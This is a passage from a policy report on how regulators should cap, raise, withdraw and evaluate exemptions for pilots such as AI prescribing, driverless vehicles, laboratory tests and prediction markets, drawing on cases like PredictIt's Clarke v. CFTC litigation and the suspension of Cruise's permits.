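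The draft defines meaningful review as a provider evaluating "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. It would also hold the company responsible as a provider and give it no protection from malpractice claims. These provisions would help with the question Mello raised and stop a company from treating a clinician's name on a prescription as proof that the clinician had checked it.

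These classes closely resemble the stages of the Doctronic pilot. The first stage looks assistive, the second looks directive, and most renewals in the third would be autonomous. One product could therefore move through all three classes as its results justified less supervision, and the law would need to specify who approves each move. The office has called the draft "not set in stone" and asked for comments. The five-month data came entirely from renewals that a physician had reviewed first, so legislators should ask for results from the later stages before they settle the rules for autonomous systems.

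## Raising the limits

When a pilot goes well, the company eventually reaches its cap and asks for a higher one. The regulator can keep the cap, raise it, move the company into the ordinary licensing system, or change the rule for everyone.

Keeping the cap makes sense if the question the pilot was meant to answer is still open. Raising it makes sense if the results are good but rare harms remain a concern, because only a larger pilot can detect them. A licence suits a product that can now meet the ordinary requirements. Changing the rule has the widest effect, because it also admits companies that never took part in the pilot and may have worse products. The regulator should therefore get results from several companies before changing it.

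Caps also rise for reasons unrelated to safety. A company may lobby for a cap based on its business plan. Users may come to depend on the service. If 900 patients have given up their doctors for an automated prescribing system, closing it would hurt them. That is a good reason to plan a careful handover, but it isn't evidence that the system is safe. Officials may also neglect an exemption, so it grows without anyone deciding to expand it. A simple check is to ask what result would have made the regulator refuse a higher cap. If nobody can name one, the evidence probably didn't affect the decision.

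### Devices for rare conditions

When few people have a condition, a manufacturer may be unable to collect the clinical evidence that ordinary approval of a medical device requires. Congress created a separate route to market for such devices in 1990, according to FDA's *Humanitarian Device Exemption*. A manufacturer using this route does not have to prove that its device works. It must instead show that the device poses no unreasonable or significant risk of illness or injury, as Mezher (2017) explains in *FDA Amends Humanitarian Device Exemption Regulations*. The manufacturer usually may not sell the device at a profit, and only facilities with ethics-board oversight may use it.

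The exemption originally covered conditions that affected fewer than 4,000 people in the United States a year. On 13 December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act changed this to "not more than 8,000", according to the FDA's *Humanitarian Use Device (HUD) Designation Program*. The figure counts everyone with the condition, whether or not they receive the device, so it is closer to a scope limit than to a cap on use. It applies to each device separately, so it does not limit the size of the whole programme. By September 2019, the FDA had approved 76 devices by this route, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA provides transparency and clarity on the HDE pathway* (2019).

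Fewer than three approvals a year is some evidence that the exemption was helping few patients, and a higher limit would help people whose conditions were slightly too common for the old one. These are arguments about access, though, and the safety record included at least one serious warning. In 2005, relying mainly on a 45-patient study, the FDA used the exemption to approve the Wingspan stent, which holds open narrowed arteries in the brain. A publicly funded trial later compared stenting plus intensive medical treatment with medical treatment alone. It stopped enrolling patients in 2011 because 14.7% of those in the stent group had a stroke or died within 30 days, compared with 5.8% of the others. The trial admitted a somewhat wider group than the FDA had approved the stent for, and the agency narrowed the approval in 2012.

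Congress kept the safety test when it doubled the threshold, so the increase was fairly modest. Congress was less careful about timing, because the threshold rose almost three years before the FDA published its final guidance on "probable benefit," which the agency weighs against a device's risks under the exemption. The FDA notes that the same Act required it to define the criteria for that benefit.

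MassDevice's *FDA releases humanitarian device exemption final guidance* reports that the Act also removed the requirement that the ethics board be local. If complications had then increased, the FDA would have struggled to tell whether the new conditions or the more distant boards were responsible.

### The limit of 2,500 vehicles

The US limit on exempt vehicles applies to each manufacturer, so ten manufacturers could together sell 25,000 a year. An exemption lasts two or three years, according to *The On-Ramp* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Venable, and the manufacturer must show that its vehicles are as safe as those that meet federal standards.

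Congress has considered raising the limit for years. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have allowed each manufacturer 25,000 vehicles in the first year, 50,000 in the second and 100,000 in later years, but the Senate did not pass it. Representative Bob Latta introduced the current House bill, the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, in February. The figure under discussion this year has been 90,000, or 36 times the present limit, but it may have been dropped. Representative Gus Bilirakis's replacement text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026), has sections on safety requirements, testing and cybersecurity but none on exemptions.

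Supporters of a higher limit argue that no company can recover the cost of designing a car without a steering wheel by selling 2,500 a year. They also complain, with good reason, about delays. General Motors requested an exemption for its Origin robotaxi in 2022 and withdrew the request in 2024, before the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had decided. NHTSA promised in *U.S. Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Streamlines Exemption Process* that companies would no longer wait for years, but it kept the limit of 2,500. Fixing the delays first was sensible, because they had held companies back more than the limit had.

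The exemption itself had produced little evidence to support a 36-fold increase. Nuro, a delivery company, won permission in 2020 for up to 5,000 small driverless vehicles over two years and never came close to that number. The robotaxi company Zoox won its exemption only in July 2026, five months after Latta introduced his bill. Other robotaxis have ordinary controls and need no exemption, so their records are evidence of how well driving software performs, but not of what happens when a car stalls at an accident and a police officer finds no steering wheel. S&P Global (2026) reported in February that the industry was divided over what proof of safety the law should require.

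The 2017 bill would have raised the limit in steps, which is better than one large jump, but the steps depended only on how much time had passed. A manufacturer with a poor safety record in its first year would still have qualified for 50,000 vehicles in the second. Congress could keep the steps and let NHTSA approve each one after reviewing the manufacturer's crashes.

NHTSA is also rewriting, for all manufacturers, the standards that assume a human driver, including those on gear selection, windscreen wipers and defrosters. It expects that individual exemptions "may no longer be necessary" once this work is complete. Some of these changes need no pilot, since wipers do little for a driverless car that relies on roof-mounted sensors. But once companies no longer need exemptions, the limit of 2,500 would no longer apply, and neither would any conditions that NHTSA had attached. The agency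 has only begun to develop standards for how well automated vehicles drive. If it finishes the design rules first, a company could build an unlimited number of cars without steering wheels before any federal standard covered their driving.

### Laboratory tests

The FDA never set a numerical limit on laboratory-developed tests. McCarter & English's *Texas District Court Vacates FDA's Final Rule Expanding Oversight to Laboratory Tests* describes these as diagnostic tests that a single laboratory, most often in a hospital, both makes and uses. After Congress expanded the FDA's power over medical devices in 1976, the agency considered these tests covered. It generally chose not to enforce the rules against them because most were simple and run in small numbers by a local laboratory.

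Over the following decades, laboratories began taking samples from across the country and selling complex genetic tests that guide cancer treatment. By 2024, the FDA estimated that about 1,200 laboratories offered some 80,000 tests of their own. No official had decided that enforcement discretion should cover an industry of that size. The policy's scope grew at first through neglect, and then patients and hospitals came to depend on the tests. The FDA proposed closer supervision in 2014 but shelved the plan in 2016 after strong opposition from laboratories.

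The evidence on safety was thin because the FDA had not asked laboratories to report problems or even to list their tests. Laboratories had to meet federal quality standards under a separate law, but inspectors under that law mainly check whether a test measures something accurately, and much less whether the result helps a doctor treat the patient. In 2015 the FDA published 20 case studies of tests that it believed had harmed patients or could have, and laboratory groups disputed many of them. Twenty cases out of tens of thousands of tests cannot establish a rate of harm, and the laboratories had no systematic data to show that the rate was low.

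In May 2024 the FDA issued a rule to end the discretion in five stages over four years. The agency still planned to let most existing tests stay on the market without its review, which shows how hard the discretion had become to reverse. The Association for Molecular Pathology called the rule "a historically unprecedented power grab", according to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Court Vacates FDA's Laboratory Developed Test (LDT) Final Rule*.

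A federal judge in Texas struck down the entire rule on 31 March 2025, five weeks before the first stage. According to Ropes & Gray's *District Court Embraces Loper Bright and Overturns FDA Laboratory Developed Test Rule* (2025), he relied on a 2024 Supreme Court decision that told judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to agencies. He found that Congress had never given the FDA authority to regulate these tests as devices. The government did not appeal. In *Federal District Court Vacates FDA's Laboratory Developed Tests Final Rule*, Gonzalez (2025) calls the FDA's enforcement discretion "purported". His law firm represented two of the plaintiffs, but the word fits the ruling, because the FDA could not choose whether to enforce requirements that never applied to these tests.

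The FDA could have learned much earlier that it lacked the power to regulate such tests. If it had tried to regulate a single risky test in the 1980s, a court could have settled the question while few patients were affected, and Congress could have granted the power. An agency that relies on enforcement discretion for a small AI pilot should confirm at the start that it has the authority to end the pilot.

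### Prediction markets and swap reporting

Relief can also spread through an industry one company at a time. Under US law many prediction-market contracts count as swaps, a type of derivative that large financial firms usually trade privately. Swap rules require an exchange to report the details of every trade to a special database. One exchange told the CFTC that the reporting fees were "approximately twenty times" what it charged for a trade, according to Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* (2026). In June 2017 the CFTC's staff sent no-action letters to two exchanges, Nadex and Cantor. The relief covered only contracts whose traders deposit enough money in advance to cover their largest possible loss. Kalshi, now the largest US prediction market, received a letter in 2021.

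On 11 December 2025 the staff issued letters to four commercial operators. Chmiel (2025), in *CFTC Spares Polymarket, Gemini, Aristotle and MIAXdx From Swap Reporting Rules*, identifies them as Polymarket US, Gemini Titan, LedgerX and Aristotle Exchange, which belongs to PredictIt's operator. The CFTC's announcement, in Mondo Visione's *CFTC Staff Issues No-Action Letters Regarding Event Contracts* (2025), described the relief as applying "only in narrow circumstances". The reporting relief was narrow, since the exchanges still had to publish their trades and report them to the CFTC in another format, but the letters did not limit the number of traders or the amount they could trade. Kalshi's monthly volume was $4.4 billion in October 2025, and Gayed (2026), in *The CFTC Made Prediction Markets Permanent. Now Every Trader Gets a File*, puts it at $98 billion a year later.

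The conditions also loosened as more operators received relief, though each operator's terms still depended on what it had asked for and when. Several early letters barred customers from clearing trades through brokers, partly over concern about how well brokers would watch for misconduct. According to Dechert's list of the letters, the staff lifted this bar for Polymarket and LedgerX in December but imposed it on Aristotle the same day. The difference may be that Polymarket and LedgerX had changed their own rules to allow brokers.

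In May 2026, CFTC staff replaced 18 separate grants of relief with one letter covering 19 exchanges and clearing houses. Larsen, Littman and colleagues (2026) write in *CFTC Staff Issues Uniform No-Action Position on Swap Reporting for Event Contracts* that newcomers could ask for the same terms and that the letter would expire once a permanent rule applied. The Commission approved that rule on 23 November, according to Crowdfund Insider's *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts* (2026). Tupikova (2026) reports in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* that it begins to apply on 29 January 2027.

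The rule makes the relief permanent and adds some duties. For example, exchanges will have to report how each contract was settled and, within a year, start sending the CFTC each trader's name, occupation and employer. When the CFTC proposed collecting this information, it said one reason was to detect insider trading, according to Seward & Kissel's *CFTC Publishes Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Prediction Markets*.

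Changing the rule for everyone was a reasonable outcome. The case for relief rested on cost and duplicate reporting, which an agency can assess without a pilot, and the CFTC kept receiving trade data throughout. But the change took nine years, and by the time the identity requirement takes effect, Kalshi's volume will have been more than 20 times its late-2025 level for over a year. Checks on insider trading would have been easier to introduce when the market was small.

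### The cost of holding a cap too long

A cap that stays too low can also hurt people. In February 2020 the FDA required laboratories to get emergency authorisation before they used their own coronavirus tests. The only authorised test came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and most public health laboratories could not use it because of a fault. The United States therefore did very little testing for most of the month. On 29 February the FDA let qualified laboratories start using their own tests before it had reviewed them.

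The same applies to robotaxis, if they turn out to be safe. At the mileage and human death rate used earlier, 90,000 robotaxis that replaced human drivers and were half as deadly would prevent about 21 more deaths a year than 2,500 would. If they were ten times as deadly, the larger fleet would cause about 390 extra deaths a year and the smaller one about 11. The possible loss is much greater than the possible gain, but the gain is large enough that a regulator should raise the cap once it has good evidence of safety.

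Low caps also protect established companies. A company that installs its driving system in an ordinary car can expand without an exemption, while a rival with a new design must stop at 2,500 vehicles a year. If the new design cost $500 million, the rival has to recover about $67,000 from each of the 7,500 vehicles it can sell under a three-year exemption. Established companies may then have reason to lobby to keep the cap. Granting relief one company at a time has a similar effect, because newcomers must wait for a letter that their competitors already hold.

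These are good arguments for deciding quickly and for moving a successful pilot into a permanent system. They are weaker arguments for a large increase before the evidence arrives, because a regulator can usually raise a cap again within months, while an established industry is hard to shrink, as the example of laboratory tests shows.

### How to raise a cap

The regulator should state before the pilot starts what evidence will justify a higher cap, and how much higher it will go. By the rule of three, the rate of serious harm after n clean cases could still be as high as 3/n, so a next stage of N cases could cause up to 3N/n harms on average. If the regulator is willing to risk at most T harms in the next stage, then

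next cap = n × T ÷ 3

Suppose a state running a prescribing pilot would accept a risk of 12 serious harms per stage. After 1,000 renewals without serious harm, it could allow 4,000, then 16,000 and then 64,000, provided no stage caused serious harm. Going straight from 1,000 to 64,000 would risk 192 harms, and a 36-fold increase, like the one under discussion for vehicles, would risk 108. If one patient was seriously harmed in the first 1,000 renewals, the upper bound on the harm rate would rise to about 4.7/n and the next cap would fall to roughly 2,500. A regulator that fears a shared flaw, or expects a different mix of cases, should raise the cap more slowly.

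The regulator should raise one limit at a time, so that if errors increase, it knows which change to reverse. Utah did this fairly well when it moved from refills to diagnosis, giving the new task its own pilot with a first stage of 100 patients.

Raising a per-person limit is safer if the total cap stays the same. A prescribing service might ask to let each patient renew ten drugs instead of two. If the state keeps the cap on total renewals, it can see how patients who take many drugs fare without allowing five times as many renewals. In 2025, by contrast, PredictIt's traders got a higher investment limit at the same time as the cap on the number of traders was removed. For vehicles, Congress could add a national cap alongside the limit for each manufacturer.

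The office that set up the pilot should not decide alone whether to expand it, because a refusal might look like an admission that its project had failed. The FDA separates two decisions on devices for rare conditions. According to its *Getting a Humanitarian Use Device to Market*, the Office of Orphan Products Development must first accept that the condition is rare enough, and only then can the manufacturer apply for the exemption. In an AI pilot, the agency responsible for the rule could decide on expansion with advice from an independent evaluator.

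Finally, relief should lapse unless somebody renews it. The FDA's discretion over laboratory tests, like its approval of Makena, had no end date, and every year of delay left more patients dependent on the tests. With an end date, however, an overworked agency could close a good service by failing to decide in time. To prevent this, the agreement can require a written decision 60 days before the relief ends. If the agency misses that deadline, the company could keep serving existing users, but not take new ones, for up to 90 days after the end date while a more senior official decides.

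## Withdrawing relief

Nobody has to justify ending an exemption that lapses on a set date, but an agency that ends one early has to deal with a company and customers who expected more time. In 2022, for example, CFTC staff tried to withdraw the prediction market PredictIt's relief, which combined a cap on traders, a cap on stakes and a research purpose. PredictIt's supporters fought the withdrawal in court for almost three years, and the market ended up with looser limits than before.

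### From Iowa to PredictIt

In February 1992, CFTC staff sent a no-action letter to professors at the University of Iowa who wanted to run a market on that year's presidential election. The professors were testing whether a market could predict elections better than polls. They expected fewer than 1,000 traders, mostly students and faculty. Each could invest up to $500, though people typically put in no more than $25. The staff asked the professors to report any change in the market immediately.

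A second letter in 1993 covered later elections, economic indicators and some exchange rates. According to the CFTC's *Concept Release on the Appropriate Regulatory Treatment of Event Contracts* (2008), some of Iowa's presidential markets had arguably given better forecasts than professional polls.

Victoria University of Wellington (2014) requested similar relief for a larger market. It argued that Iowa's limits shut out people with useful information, and that one person could distort the price in a market with few traders. Three professors and an administrator would oversee the project without pay. Aristotle, a for-profit company in Washington, would check traders' identities and process their payments. The CFTC's staff granted the relief in October 2014, with caps of 5,000 traders in each contract and $850 for each trader.

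| | Iowa, 1992 and 1993 | PredictIt, 2014 | PredictIt, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the market | Unpaid faculty | Unpaid professors and an administrator | A non-profit with a board of academics, who may receive pay |
| Role of for-profit companies | None mentioned | Identity checks | Day-to-day operation |
| Political contracts | Elections | Presidential races and control of Congress | Most political events, except war, terrorism and assassination |
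| Advertising | None | Limited, with a warning that the market is unregulated | As in 2014 |
| End date | After the 1992 elections, then none | None | None |

The 2014 letter left several problems for later. It had no end date, so the market would continue until somebody acted. It did not require the university to publish research, or to report changes as the Iowa professors had to. The university had written that it might add foreign elections and other "significant Political Events", but the staff's letter listed only presidential races, control of Congress and interest rates, so each side could later cite a document that supported its own reading.

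### The withdrawal

CFTC staff withdrew the letter on 4 August 2022 (CFTC, 2022). They listed nine terms of the original relief and wrote that the university had not complied, but identified no specific breach. They also ordered PredictIt to close its remaining contracts by 15 February 2023, even those that met every term. Powell (2022) reported in *CFTC tells PredictIt to wind down non-compliant political betting markets* that PredictIt maintained that all its open markets were within the terms, but stopped adding new ones.

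The deadline was especially harmful to traders holding contracts on the 2024 elections, which would close before the results were known. For example, a trader might have paid 30 cents for a contract that would pay $1 if a certain candidate became president. If the price was 20 cents when the market closed, the trader would lose a third of that money even if the candidate later won. According to Courthouse News, PredictIt's supporters told the court that about 2,000 traders closed their accounts in the last weeks of 2022 and that trading fell to 24% of its long-term average. By reducing trading, the order was also damaging the price data researchers wanted to study.

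The staff published their reasons seven months after the withdrawal. In a replacement letter of 2 March 2023, CFTC (2023) staff made four main complaints:

- **Control:** Aristotle was running the market instead of the university.
- **Payment:** Aristotle was paying a company that the university owned, although the university had promised that nobody would profit.
- **Fees:** PredictIt took 10% of traders' profits and 5% of every withdrawal, which looked like more than a small market would need to cover its costs.
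- **Scope:** The market had offered contracts on matters such as the number of Ebola cases in the United States, whether Pope Francis would leave office, and how often Donald Trump would tweet in a week.

The complaint about control was strong. When PredictIt launched, GlobeNewswire's *Innovative Political Prediction Market Launches Today* (2014) described Aristotle as providing support such as identity checks, a much smaller role than running the market. The complaint about fees was plausible but unproven. A trader who deposited $100, made a profit of $50 and withdrew everything would pay $12.25, almost a quarter of the profit. But the staff gave no figures for PredictIt's costs, and the 2014 letter had not required accounts. The complaint about scope was strong for questions about Ebola. It was weaker for political questions, such as whether Iran would agree to a nuclear deal, because the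 university's request had mentioned other political events.

None of the four complaints concerned the caps on traders or stakes. The staff added that PredictIt had taken up far too much of their time and had kept listing unsuitable contracts for years despite their objections. The staff were partly to blame for this, because they had repeatedly objected without acting, which gave PredictIt little reason to take the limit on which contracts it could list seriously.

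The staff could easily have given reasons when they withdrew the relief in August 2022. They had already told the university about the complaints over control, payment and scope at a private meeting on 8 June.

### Clarke v. CFTC

Aristotle sued in a Texas federal court in September 2022, together with traders and academics but not the university. The trial judge had not ruled as the deadline approached, so they went to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Twenty days before the market was due to close, the Fifth Circuit ordered the CFTC to let it stay open. In *Clarke v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2023), two of the three judges on the panel then concluded that the withdrawal was probably unlawful.

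The judges first had to decide whether a court could review the withdrawal at all. The CFTC argued that a no-action letter only describes what staff will recommend, so withdrawing one has no legal effect. Judge Kyle Duncan disagreed in the majority opinion, concluding that the letter was a licence. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, defines a licence to include any "form of permission". The university had wanted permission to run an unregistered market before it spent heavily on one, and the staff had written that they would "allow" its changes to the Iowa model.

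A court can usually review only an agency's final decisions. Duncan thought this one was final because nobody could appeal it within the agency. It also had legal consequences, since under the CFTC's rules the recipient of a no-action letter "may rely" on it.

The CFTC also relied on *Heckler v. Chaney*, under which courts generally cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce a rule. Duncan replied that the plaintiffs were instead challenging how the agency had withdrawn a promise. An outsider who objected to the CFTC granting such a letter might still have no case.

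Once the court could review the withdrawal, the August letter was hard to defend. The staff had not explained what the university had done wrong, why the market had to close by February, or why a milder measure would not work. The staff also had to consider that traders and researchers had relied on the market for years.

Duncan held that the March letter came too late to count, and that sending it had violated the court's order protecting the market. He would have rejected its reasoning anyway. Before an agency revokes a licence, it must normally give the holder a chance to "demonstrate or achieve compliance". The CFTC had only invited the university to object. Its staff had also refused to let existing contracts run until they expired, saying the university would probably break the terms again, but they did not explain why past breaches made future ones likely. They claimed monitoring PredictIt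 would waste public money but did not estimate the cost.

The court did not decide whether the university had broken the terms. A better-prepared withdrawal on the same grounds might have succeeded.

Judge James Graves dissented, arguing that when staff say they will not recommend enforcement, they are not giving formal consent. The letter bound only the division that issued it and left the commissioners free to sue PredictIt. He knew of no court that had treated a no-action letter as a final decision, and three other federal appeals courts had ruled that such letters were not final. Judge James Ho, who joined Duncan, acknowledged this conflict but wrote that the court did not yet need a definitive answer, because it was only deciding whether the market could stay open during the lawsuit.

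Graves was right about the letter's formal effect, but his approach would let an agency order a market to close without having to explain why. Brookings' *How betting platform PredictIt's legal struggle could hamper regulators* notes how much the court relied on the words "may rely". The CFTC could delete those words from its rules, but companies would then have little reason to ask for a letter, since they could not rely on it.

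Legal writers disagree about the ruling. *The New Frontier of Guidance Reviewability* sides with Graves, arguing that no-action letters are a kind of prosecutorial discretion that courts should leave alone. *An Inch or a Mile* (2025) describes the decision as a road map for companies that want to challenge informal guidance. Kumar, Molesworth and colleagues (2023), in *Court to CFTC*, warn that agencies may now grant no-action relief less often and more slowly. That would be a loss, but the ruling does not require much. The staff already had their complaints in June 2022 and could have put them in writing, given the university 60 days to respond and fix what it could, and then explained their decision in a few pages.

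### The settlement and the exchange licence

In January 2025 the plaintiffs accused the CFTC of hiding its real motive for withdrawing relief. According to the *Plaintiffs' Motion for Leave to File Third Amended Complaint* (2025), other institutions had cited PredictIt when they asked to offer their own political contracts, which created a political problem for the agency's leaders. No court tested this claim, because the two sides settled that July. Such a problem could plausibly arise, though, because an agency that has made one exception needs a good reason to refuse the next applicant.

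Under the settlement, CFTC staff let the university transfer the market to a new non-profit, the Prediction Market Research Consortium. A board of American academics decides which contracts to list, and the consortium can remove board members only for cause, which gives them some independence. Aristotle may run the market from day to day. The staff also removed the limit on the number of traders and raised each trader's limit to $3,500, partly to make trading easier.

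The new terms permit much of what the staff complained about in 2023. They allow for-profit operation and contracts on court decisions, government appointments and most other political events. Some of the changes are improvements. The consortium must provide proof of compliance when staff request it, and it cannot transfer the relief to a buyer. It may spend trading fees on research, but the letter does not require it to produce any.

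The trial court entered final judgment on 22 July 2025. According to PredictIt's announcement (2025), the judgment declared the earlier attempts to close the market invalid and barred the CFTC from trying again because of the market's current structure and features. If that account is accurate, the failed withdrawal left the agency with less power over PredictIt than it had in 2014, when its staff could end the relief at their discretion.

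Aristotle had meanwhile applied for full licences to run an exchange and a clearing house, which guarantees that traders get paid. Bloomberg Law's *PredictIt Gains CFTC Approval to Launch Regulated Exchange* (2025) reported that the CFTC granted them in September 2025, almost four years after Aristotle applied. Breen explains in *Underdog Acquires Aristotle Exchange To Bring Prediction Markets In-House* that the licences were for a separate platform. PredictIt therefore did not move into the ordinary licensing system, which would have been the ideal end to a successful pilot's exemption. According to Bloomberg Law's *Fantasy Sports Firm Underdog Acquires Derivatives Exchange* (2026), Aristotle sold the licensed businesses to Underdog in March 2026 and kept PredictIt, which still operates under the no-action letter.

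### A research project or a betting business

PredictIt's supporters see it as a sound experiment that the CFTC nearly ended without cause. The plaintiffs counted more than 140 academics who had used its data in teaching or research, and news organisations regularly quoted its prices. CFTC staff never accused PredictIt of exceeding its caps and did not identify any election it had harmed.

Its data also helped answer the Iowa professors' original question. Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang of Vanderbilt University studied more than 2,500 political markets from the last five weeks of the 2024 presidential campaign. They found that 93% of PredictIt's markets predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% of Kalshi's and 67% of Polymarket's. PredictIt still had its old caps at the time, so they had evidently not ruined its forecasts. The comparison does not prove that small stakes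 make a market more accurate, because the three companies offered different contracts.

The less flattering view is that PredictIt was a betting business with a research label. A for-profit company ran it and charged substantial fees. Courthouse News reported that most of its more than 50,000 users placed small bets for fun, but that some relied on it as their main source of income and had tens of thousands of dollars on the site. The rules allowed this because the $850 limit applied to each contract separately. By July 2025, PredictIt (2025) claimed more than 400,000 users.

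The evidence fits the second view of how Aristotle ran the market and the first view of how the CFTC tried to close it. Researchers got useful data, but mostly as a by-product of betting, since the relief did not require any particular study. The agency also never said what it wanted to learn. In 2024, a federal judge ruled that the CFTC could not block Kalshi's contracts on control of Congress, and the agency later dropped its appeal. That lawsuit did far more to open election betting than ten years of PredictIt's data. Radde (2026), in *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*, puts trading on this year's elections at $2.7 billion.

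### Cruise and Waymo in California

California's permits for driverless cars are ordinary licences, not exemptions, but the state has had to withdraw permission from companies at short notice. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

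Cruise employees met California DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV, the employees showed a video that ended when the car first stopped, and did not mention the dragging. The DMV heard about the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise said it had shown the whole video at the meeting. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that employees had tried to, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it properly. The employees knew about the dragging but did not bring it up. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators.

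On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars with immediate effect. It gave its reasons, including findings that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It also told Cruise how to apply to get the permits back and let it continue testing with a safety driver. The DMV treated Cruise more fairly than the CFTC treated PredictIt, which got much more time but no reasons and no way to put things right.

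The DMV had already tried a milder measure in August 2023, when it asked Cruise to halve its fleet, to at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night, after one of them collided with a fire engine. Reducing the fleet makes sense when the concern is how often the cars crash, but it does not help when the regulator cannot trust the company's account of a crash, because that doubt applies to every car still on the road. Cruise never returned to driverless service in California, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

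California restricted Waymo more narrowly. On 11 November 2026 it barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo, which reported no collisions or injuries, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. A week later its cars were still running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week.

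### Why narrowing is easier than ending a service

A regulator has less to prove when it removes one part of a service than when it stops the whole service. California needed evidence about how Waymo's cars behaved on freeways. To stop the whole service, it would also have had to justify ending half a million city rides a week. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than with comparable human drivers. If that is right, passengers who switched to ordinary cars would face more than five times as many injury crashes per mile.

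A narrower order also harms fewer people, so officials are more willing to issue it early and to reverse it if they are wrong. The company keeps some income while it fixes the problem, and it has a reason to cooperate because it wants the lost part back. If the company sues, the agency can show that it considered something milder than closure, which the CFTC could not do in *Clarke*.

The staff could have narrowed PredictIt's contracts in the same way in 2015, by stopping new ones on Ebola and tweets and letting the existing ones expire. This would have cost traders almost nothing. Control of the market was a harder problem because it affected every contract, but the staff could have given the university a deadline to take back control or find another non-profit to take over. The 2025 settlement came three years late but did roughly that.

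A partial ban works only if the fault is confined to the activity that the regulator bans. A car that drives around police vehicles on a freeway might also do so on a city street, so California should ask Waymo to show why the same software is safe there. Removing one drug from an AI prescribing pilot is enough if the system has a wrong dosage rule for that drug, but not if it misreads patients' answers, since that could affect every prescription.

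An official can make narrowing easier by dividing the permission before launch, for example by drug group, neighbourhood or type of contract. The company should report results for each part separately. Otherwise the regulator may know that something is going wrong but not which part to stop.

### Terms to write before launch

The agreement should state what triggers a response and what the agency will do first. The time periods below are suggestions for a pilot in which mistakes can injure people.

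| Trigger | First response | Chance to fix the problem |
|---|---|---|
| The company does something outside the permitted scope | Stop that activity | 30 days |
| The company misses a report or a research deadline | Stop admitting new users | 30 days |
| Results fall below a stated benchmark | Return to the previous stage of review | Until the next scheduled decision |
| A serious injury, or a fault that could cause one | Suspend the affected part the same day | After the suspension begins |
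| The company hides or falsifies safety information | Suspend all unsupervised use the same day | After an independent check of its records |

The last trigger should be tied to a clear duty. After a serious incident, the company should hand over complete recordings and logs within 24 hours, along with a written account of everything it knows. The Cruise case shows that a presentation at a meeting is not enough.

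**Notice and reasons.** Except in emergencies, the agency should send the company a written notice that identifies the term it breached, describes how, and includes the evidence. If the company does not fix the problem, the final decision should explain why a narrower measure would not work and why the closing date is reasonable. By following these terms, the agency would answer most of the court's objections in *Clarke*, but a withdrawal based on weak reasons would still fail.

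**Emergency suspension.** Federal law lets an agency skip the warning and the chance to comply when the licence holder acted wilfully, or when public health, interest or safety requires it. An agreement can build on this by allowing immediate suspension, followed by written reasons within three working days and a hearing within 30 days. The suspension should continue until the agency is satisfied that the problem is fixed, because a suspension that expires automatically could put a dangerous system back into use. The agency should use this power sparingly, and not for cases like PredictIt, which would have been hard to call an emergency after eight years.

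**Existing users.** The company should prepare a closing plan before it accepts its first user and set aside enough money to carry it out. A prediction market could plan to stop offering new contracts and let existing ones run until the event is decided. A prescribing service should plan to give patients enough medicine to last until they can see a clinician. The company should also tell users at the start that the service may close early. This warning would weaken, but not defeat, a later claim that they had relied on the service. PredictIt's advertising had to describe the market as experimental and unregulated, and the court still gave weight to its traders' reliance.

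The company may also want to end the relief early, as the AI lender Upstart did with its no-action letter in 2022. The company's duties to look after users and hand over data should apply whichever side ends the relief.

**No property right.** The agreement should state that the relief is temporary, that the company cannot sell it, and that lawfully ending it creates no right to compensation. The US Constitution bars the government from taking property without due process, and a government benefit can count as property if the law entitles the recipient to keep it. If an agreement lets the agency withdraw relief only for listed causes, a company could claim such an entitlement. The list of triggers should therefore state that the agency may also act for other reasons, as long as it explains them. Utah's agreement with Doctronic goes further and lets either side leave for any reason, which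 avoids the property claim but gives patients and investors little idea of what to expect.

A clause like this would not keep the agency out of court. In its 2014 letter, the CFTC reserved the power to terminate PredictIt's relief at the staff's discretion, but the Fifth Circuit still reviewed the withdrawal. Whether the document is called a letter, a pilot or a sandbox would probably not matter to that court if it gives the company permission it can rely on. Other federal appeals courts may disagree, and state agencies are subject to their own states' laws.

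An exemption may outlast its end date. The federal statute that protects licence holders from sudden withdrawal also keeps a licence for a continuing activity in force while the agency considers a renewal application, provided the holder applied on time and followed the agency's rules. If a court treats an exemption as a licence, a company could therefore keep operating past the end date because the agency was slow to decide. This is another reason to require a written decision on renewal before the term ends.

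## Judging whether the exemption worked

Even if a pilot stays within its caps and ends on schedule, people may disagree about whether it worked because they are measuring different outcomes. The company may point to its growth and the agency to a lack of complaints. An evaluator has to assess four outcomes separately: benefit to companies, benefit to users, harm, and change in the rules.

### Four outcomes

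Suppose an AI lender raises $50 million during a pilot. Most of its borrowers pay lower rates than their banks would have charged, but several hundred take loans they can't afford and default. The legislature then repeals the rule for unrelated reasons. The exemption helped the company and most of its customers, hurt some others, and had no effect on the law.

| Outcome | Evidence it needs | What evaluators often use instead |
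|---|---|---|
| Benefit to companies | Funding, sales and survival, compared with similar companies outside the pilot | Number of participants |
| Benefit to users | Price, access or health, compared with what the same people would otherwise have had | Number of users, or satisfaction scores |
| Harm | Injuries and losses per use, including those to outsiders, found by active follow-up | Number of complaints |
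| Change in the rules | A public decision that relies on the pilot's results | A report with recommendations |

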